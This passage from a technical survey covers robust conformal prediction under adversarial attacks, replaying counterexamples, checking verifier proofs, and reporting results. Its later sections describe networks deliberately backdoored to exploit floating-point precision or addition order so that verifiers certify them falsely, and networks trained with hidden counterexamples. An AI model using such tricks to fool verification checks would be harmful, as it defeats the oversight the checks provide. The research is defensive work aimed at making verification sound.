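3. For a new image, return every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

This works because a new image from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. An attacked image no longer comes from the same source, so the guarantee fails.

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses neural network verifiers to restore the coverage guarantee in two ways. Robust inference keeps the ordinary threshold but includes a label if its score could be low enough anywhere in the ball around the received image. The original image lies in that ball, so the set contains every label that the original image would have received. Robust calibration replaces each calibration score with an upper bound on its value in the ball around that calibration image.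 This raises the threshold, and no verifier is needed once the system is in use.

Both methods need a bound for each input separately. Coverage, like calibration, is an average over many inputs, but bounding each input's score is enough to protect it.

The table shows measured coverage under a gradient attack and the average number of labels per set, for a coverage target of 90%. The l2 radius is 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for the others.

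| Method | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100) | TinyImageNet (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.8%, 1.7 labels | 89.0%, 6.7 | 88.6%, 38 |
| Smoothing | 100%, 10 | 100%, 100 | 100%, 200 |
| Smoothing, with adjusted scores | 98.3%, 8.4 | 92.5%, 26 | 93.1%, 91 |
| Robust inference | 98.6%, 4.5 | 97.1%, 23 | 95.8%, 72 |
| Robust calibration | 99.5%, 5.0 | 98.3%, 24 | 96.5%, 78 |

The verified sets are much smaller than those from smoothing, which include every label unless the adjustment is applied. They are still about two to three times as large as the ordinary sets, and the attack lowered the ordinary sets' coverage by only one or two points. The attacks were also tiny, since an l2 radius of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, spread evenly, changes each pixel value by about a seventh of one brightness level. In a regression task with larger changes, where a network predicted the rewards in a simulated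 game, ordinary coverage dropped to 74.5%, while the two robust methods kept 98.5% and 96.6%.

The verifier took about 0.5 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 7.2 seconds for the larger CIFAR-100 network. Jeary and colleagues acknowledge that the verifiers limit the size of network their method can handle.

Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, avoid this by training the network so that no logit can change by more than the l2 distance its input moves. A label's score is one minus a sigmoid applied to its logit divided by a constant $T$, so moving the input by up to $\varepsilon$ changes the score by at most $\varepsilon/(4T)$. With $T = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, for example, the bound is 0.05 for every image and label, and computing it doesn't require a solver.

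On ImageNet at ε = 0.02, their sets averaged 111 labels with 97.4% coverage and took 0.012 seconds per image to compute. A smoothing method with 1,024 noisy copies took 7.9 seconds per image and returned all 1,000 labels. (Newer smoothing methods need far less sampling. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) lists one from 2025 that uses a single noisy copy.) A set of 111 labels is an improvement on 1,000, but few people could act on it. The guarantee also applies only to l2 changes.

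Massena and colleagues offer another option for users who want to keep prediction sets small. They leave the ordinary sets unchanged and prove a bound on how far an attack could reduce their coverage. For each image in separate evaluation data, they check whether the true label would stay in the prediction set under the worst permitted change, then correct the count for sampling error. The evaluation data must be separate to avoid an error, amounting to overfitting, that they found had invalidated two earlier guarantees of this kind.

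These methods do not require a single network. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes what may be the closest existing work, a 2025 method that combines models trained on separate parts of the data and also protects against poisoned training data. A deep ensemble trains every member on all the data, but it can still use robust calibration directly. Robust calibration requires the lowest averaged probability of the correct class in the ball around each calibration image, and Wei and colleagues already compute a lower bound on this to bound the NLL. At their speeds for small digit networks, 4,500 calibration images would take about 115 hours on one processor with joint analysis, or a little over four hours with separate analysis and linear softmax bounds.

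## Checking a counterexample or a proof

The attack values and certified bounds in the previous sections come from software, which can have bugs and make rounding errors. A counterexample is easy to check because it is a single input, and anyone can run the ensemble on it. A proof covers every input in the set, and most verifiers return only UNSAT, so checking a proof usually means checking how the verifier reached that result.

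### Replaying a counterexample

1. Take only the input from the solver's answer, and discard the logits and objective value that came with it.
2. Convert the input to the format that the deployed system accepts, such as whole brightness levels or 32-bit numbers.
3. Confirm that the converted input lies in the input set, with no tolerance.
4. Run it through every member of the deployed ensemble, with the precision, hardware and batch size of normal operation.
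5. Recompute the objective with the real softmax and the deployed averaging rule.
6. Check that the violation is too large for numerical error to explain.

Kaulen and colleagues describe the first step as a rule of the 2025 competition. Some tools reported no outputs, or outputs that differed from the network's, so the organisers ignored all reported outputs and ran the inputs through the network again.

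The conversion in step 2 can lower the objective, and the attack value is the objective after conversion. If the original image has whole brightness levels and ε is a whole number of levels, rounding can't move an image out of the l∞ ball of radius ε around the original.

Step 3 allows no tolerance because a tolerance would change the problem being checked. Earlier competitions allowed small violations of the constraints. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the permitted set, and both answers would count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy the constraints exactly and to be run in one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes network files.

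Step 5 matters most when the solver used a simplified objective, such as summed logits in place of averaged probabilities. If every member gives the true class a probability below about $10^{-45}$, the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number, the program computes a probability of zero and an infinite NLL. Computing the logarithm directly from the logits avoids this.

For step 6, the 2026 rules have a separate category for counterexamples that meet the output condition only with a tolerance of 0.0001, which earn full points but can't overturn another tool's proof. If each ensemble member's logits are off by at most 0.0001, the difference between any two of its logits changes by at most 0.0002. Each member's probability for the true class then changes by a factor of at most $e^{0.0002}$, and so does the average, so the NLL changes by at most 0.0002. An NLL that exceeds the claimed limit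 by 0.01 is therefore a real violation, while an excess of 0.0001 could be rounding error.

An input that fails the replay doesn't prove the property either. The result is "unknown", since a real counterexample may exist elsewhere.

### How a solver can accept an impossible activation

Failed replays often come from the constants in a mixed-integer encoding. In the running example, the second member is $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 0.4)$, and the correct constants are 0.6 and 1.4. Suppose someone plays safe and sets both to a million:

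$$h_2 \ge 0, \quad h_2 \ge x + 0.4, \quad h_2 \le x + 0.4 + 10^6(1 - a_2), \quad h_2 \le 10^6 a_2$$

This encoding is still correct if $a_2$ is exactly 0 or 1. But solvers calculate with rounded numbers, so they also accept values close to 0 or 1. We assume here that the solver accepts any value within 0.00001 of a whole number.

At $x = -1$, the unit's input is −0.6 and its true output is zero. The solver may set $a_2 = 0.00001$, which it accepts as 0 within its tolerance. The last inequality then allows $h_2$ to reach $10^6 \times 0.00001 = 10$, and the third allows far more. The solver can therefore report that $f_2 - f_1$ reaches at least 10, although the true maximum is 0.4. With the correct constant of 1.4, the same tolerance would allow $h_2$ to reach only 0.000014.

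Replaying $x = -1$ gives a difference of zero, which exposes the error. It doesn't recover the true worst input, which the solver may have discarded because no input's true difference exceeds the incorrect value of 10. One remedy is to tighten the constants. Another is to fix each binary variable at its rounded value and solve the remaining linear program again, which forces $h_2$ to be zero because $a_2$ is then exactly 0.

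In this case the tolerance only adds impossible points, so the reported maximum is still a valid upper bound, but a useless one. A false proof requires an error that removes real points, such as a constant that is too small or rounding inside the solver.

### Three checks on a proof

The first check is whether the encoded network matches the deployed one. A user can run several thousand inputs through both the file that the verifier read and the deployed ensemble, then compare the logits and averaged probabilities. This can reveal missing preprocessing, outdated weights or classes in the wrong order. The same inputs can test the ranges that the verifier computed for the hidden units. If any unit takes a value outside its range, the proof is unreliable. This range check would also catch a big-M constant that is too small, but only if one of the inputs drives the unit past it. ACT includes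 a check of this kind.

The second check is whether the verifier rounded its bounds safely, with lower bounds rounded down and upper bounds rounded up. Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, used interval arithmetic to round safely on six networks. With input intervals 0.02 wide, plain intervals gave an average output width of 210. Expressing each unit as a formula in the inputs reduced the width to 0.41, with average times below 0.1 seconds per network on an ordinary processor. Safe rounding is therefore practical, at least for networks of this size. A claim of safe rounding may not cover every mode of a tool, so users should check which modes it covers. PyRAT's developers, for example, claim floating-point soundness for calculations on the processor but not on a graphics card.

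The third thing to check is what the tool counts as a pass. If the tool times out, crashes or runs out of memory, the question stays open, and the competition awards no points. Even "UNSAT" isn't always a proof. SobolBox samples outputs, looks for their extremes and answers UNSAT if the range it found contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox gave 204 of the UNSAT answers counted in the 2026 competition.

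### Proofs about real numbers, programs that round

A proof can pass all three checks and still not hold for the deployed network. Verifiers treat the network as computing with exact real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, $2^{24} + 1$ rounds to $2^{24}$, so $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0 instead of the 1 it gives in 64-bit arithmetic. The order of the additions also matters, since $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ gives 1 at either precision.

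In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that floating-point errors can invalidate proofs in practice. For an already trained network, they searched for inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness results. They also built networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong answers.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues attacked the verifier's arithmetic. According to *No Soundness in the Real World*, they built a network that exploits numerical errors in mixed-integer solvers. The network fooled MIPVerify and two other optimisation-based verifiers, but not those based purely on bound propagation.

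*No Soundness in the Real World* argues that even a verifier with perfect arithmetic would check the wrong object, the real-number network instead of the deployed program. The paper calls a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds are correct for the real-number network, and practically sound if they cover every output that the deployed program can produce. To show the difference, the paper takes a digit classifier and adds a hidden unit that calculates a sum like $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$. The result depends on the program's floating-point precision, and a backdoor uses it to change the predictions at one precision only. Accuracy is 0.11% at that precision and 98.11% at the other.

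Three more backdoors respond to the order in which numbers are added. The paper tested them in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes. It also tested eight verifiers in ten configurations.

| Backdoor | Environments that triggered it | Configurations fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Order, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
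| Order, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Precision | Any with the chosen precision | 10 of 10 |

Step 4 of the replay includes the batch size because, with the first backdoor, changing it from 1 to 10 on the same graphics card and library raised accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%. Every verifier missed the hardest backdoor, but it never activated, so its practical danger is less clear.

These networks are deliberately sabotaged, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce them. For an ensemble that hasn't been sabotaged, rounding matters mainly when a proof succeeds by a tiny margin. If rounding can change each deployed logit by at most η, adding 2η to a certified bound on the NLL covers that error, but not rounding in the softmax or the average. A proof about the predicted class needs a lead of more than 2η. The bound η must also be proved, because differences measured on test inputs could miss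 a backdoor.

Bound propagation can cover the deployed program if it follows the same order of operations, precision and rounding, which requires a deterministic environment. Graphics cards often don't provide one. *TAO* (2025) lists the causes, including fused operations and changes in scheduling.

The alternative is to verify the program's code itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for general program verifiers on 912 tasks. In its basic setting, ESBMC solved 162 tasks, gave no wrong answers, and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones.

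### Planted counterexamples

Competitions normally detect a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. In 2023, Marabou reported verifying every instance of a transformer benchmark on which no participant had found a counterexample. These results later turned out to be unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore trained networks with known errors. One part of the training loss makes the network misclassify chosen points by only a small margin, and the other part, adversarial training, hides these errors from attacks. They kept a point only if strong attacks, including gradient searches with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, failed to find a counterexample. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. In two networks they examined more closely, the counterexamples lay on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified input.

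Any claim to have verified one of these instances is false. The table gives the number of false claims.

| Verifier | False proofs | Where |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting ReLUs | 10 | Networks with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting ReLUs | 10 | The same networks |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | One network with tanh units, two transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | Transformers unsupported |
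| PyRAT | 0 | Transformers unsupported |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed together because both used a library called auto_LiRPA, which wrongly assumed that pooling windows never overlap or leave gaps. Its developers have fixed the bug. A second verifier is therefore a weak check if it shares code with the first. SuperSimple, for example, also uses auto_LiRPA, so its agreement with α,β-CROWN counts for less than PyRAT's would.

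In the 2026 competition, five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had no answers marked incorrect. α,β-CROWN had one, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate had 955, partly because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. These counts include both invalid counterexamples and false proofs. SAT ReLU, with 100 known answers, and a new version of SoundnessBench, with 60 instances, provided a more direct test. Ladner and colleagues say they will explore using known answers as the ground truth.

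The values that attacks have already found on an ensemble provide a similar test without extra computation. If an attack has found an NLL of 0.6, the verifier must never prove that the NLL stays below 0.5. Another useful test is to run the whole pipeline on an ensemble with a known maximum, such as the running example. An ensemble of two identical members also works, because their disagreement is always zero and any "counterexample" reveals an error.

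### Proofs that another program can check

Some verifiers can output a certificate with an UNSAT answer, as *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes for Marabou. The certificate is a tree that records how the verifier split the problem into cases. Each leaf has a list of weights for combining the linear constraints into a contradiction. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) bases these weights on the Farkas lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities.

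In the running example, a certificate for the claim that $f_2 - f_1$ never reaches 0.5 needs only two leaves:

- If the second member's ReLU is inactive, $h_2 = 0$. Then $f_2 - f_1 = -2h_1$, which is at most 0 because $h_1 \ge 0$.
- If it is active, $h_2 = x + 0.4$. Adding $h_1 \ge 0$ and $h_1 \ge x$ gives $2h_1 \ge x$, so $f_2 - f_1 = x + 0.4 - 2h_1 \le 0.4$.

A checker only has to confirm that the leaves cover every case and to add up the inequalities, which is much simpler than finding the proof. If the check fails, the claim may still be true, because numerical errors sometimes invalidate only the certificate.

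The main obstacle is the size of the certificates. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a certificate grows with the number of splits, so analyzing an ensemble jointly would produce especially large ones. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tries to make the certificates smaller.

The checker must also be reliable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's checker is part of Marabou. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports a first certified checker, but says the range of certified solvers still has to grow. Marabou's certificates cover piecewise-linear networks, so a certificate for averaged probabilities would also have to justify each softmax bound. No certificate of this kind shows that the encoding matches the deployed ensemble. Competition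 tools don't yet have to produce certificates, though Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal.

### What to report

Someone who wants to repeat or rely on a result needs at least the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Objective | The formula, whether it uses logits or probabilities, and how it treats ties |
| Input set | The norm, the radius in raw units, the pixel limits and the choice of original inputs |
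| Members | The exact network files, preprocessing, averaging rule, precision and hardware |
| Attack value | The value after replay, the input itself and the number of restarts |
| Certified bound | The value, the tool and its version, and whether the proof covers real numbers or the deployed program |
| Tolerance | The solver's tolerances and the one for the replay |
| Unsolved cases | The number of timeouts, crashes and memory failures, the time limit and the best bound at that point |

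Averages should include unsolved cases too. Suppose the solver finishes on 90 of 100 images, with an average certified NLL of 0.2, and times out on the other ten, whose bounds average 1.5 at that point. The certified average for the whole set is 0.33. Reporting 0.2 would leave out the images that were hardest to verify.
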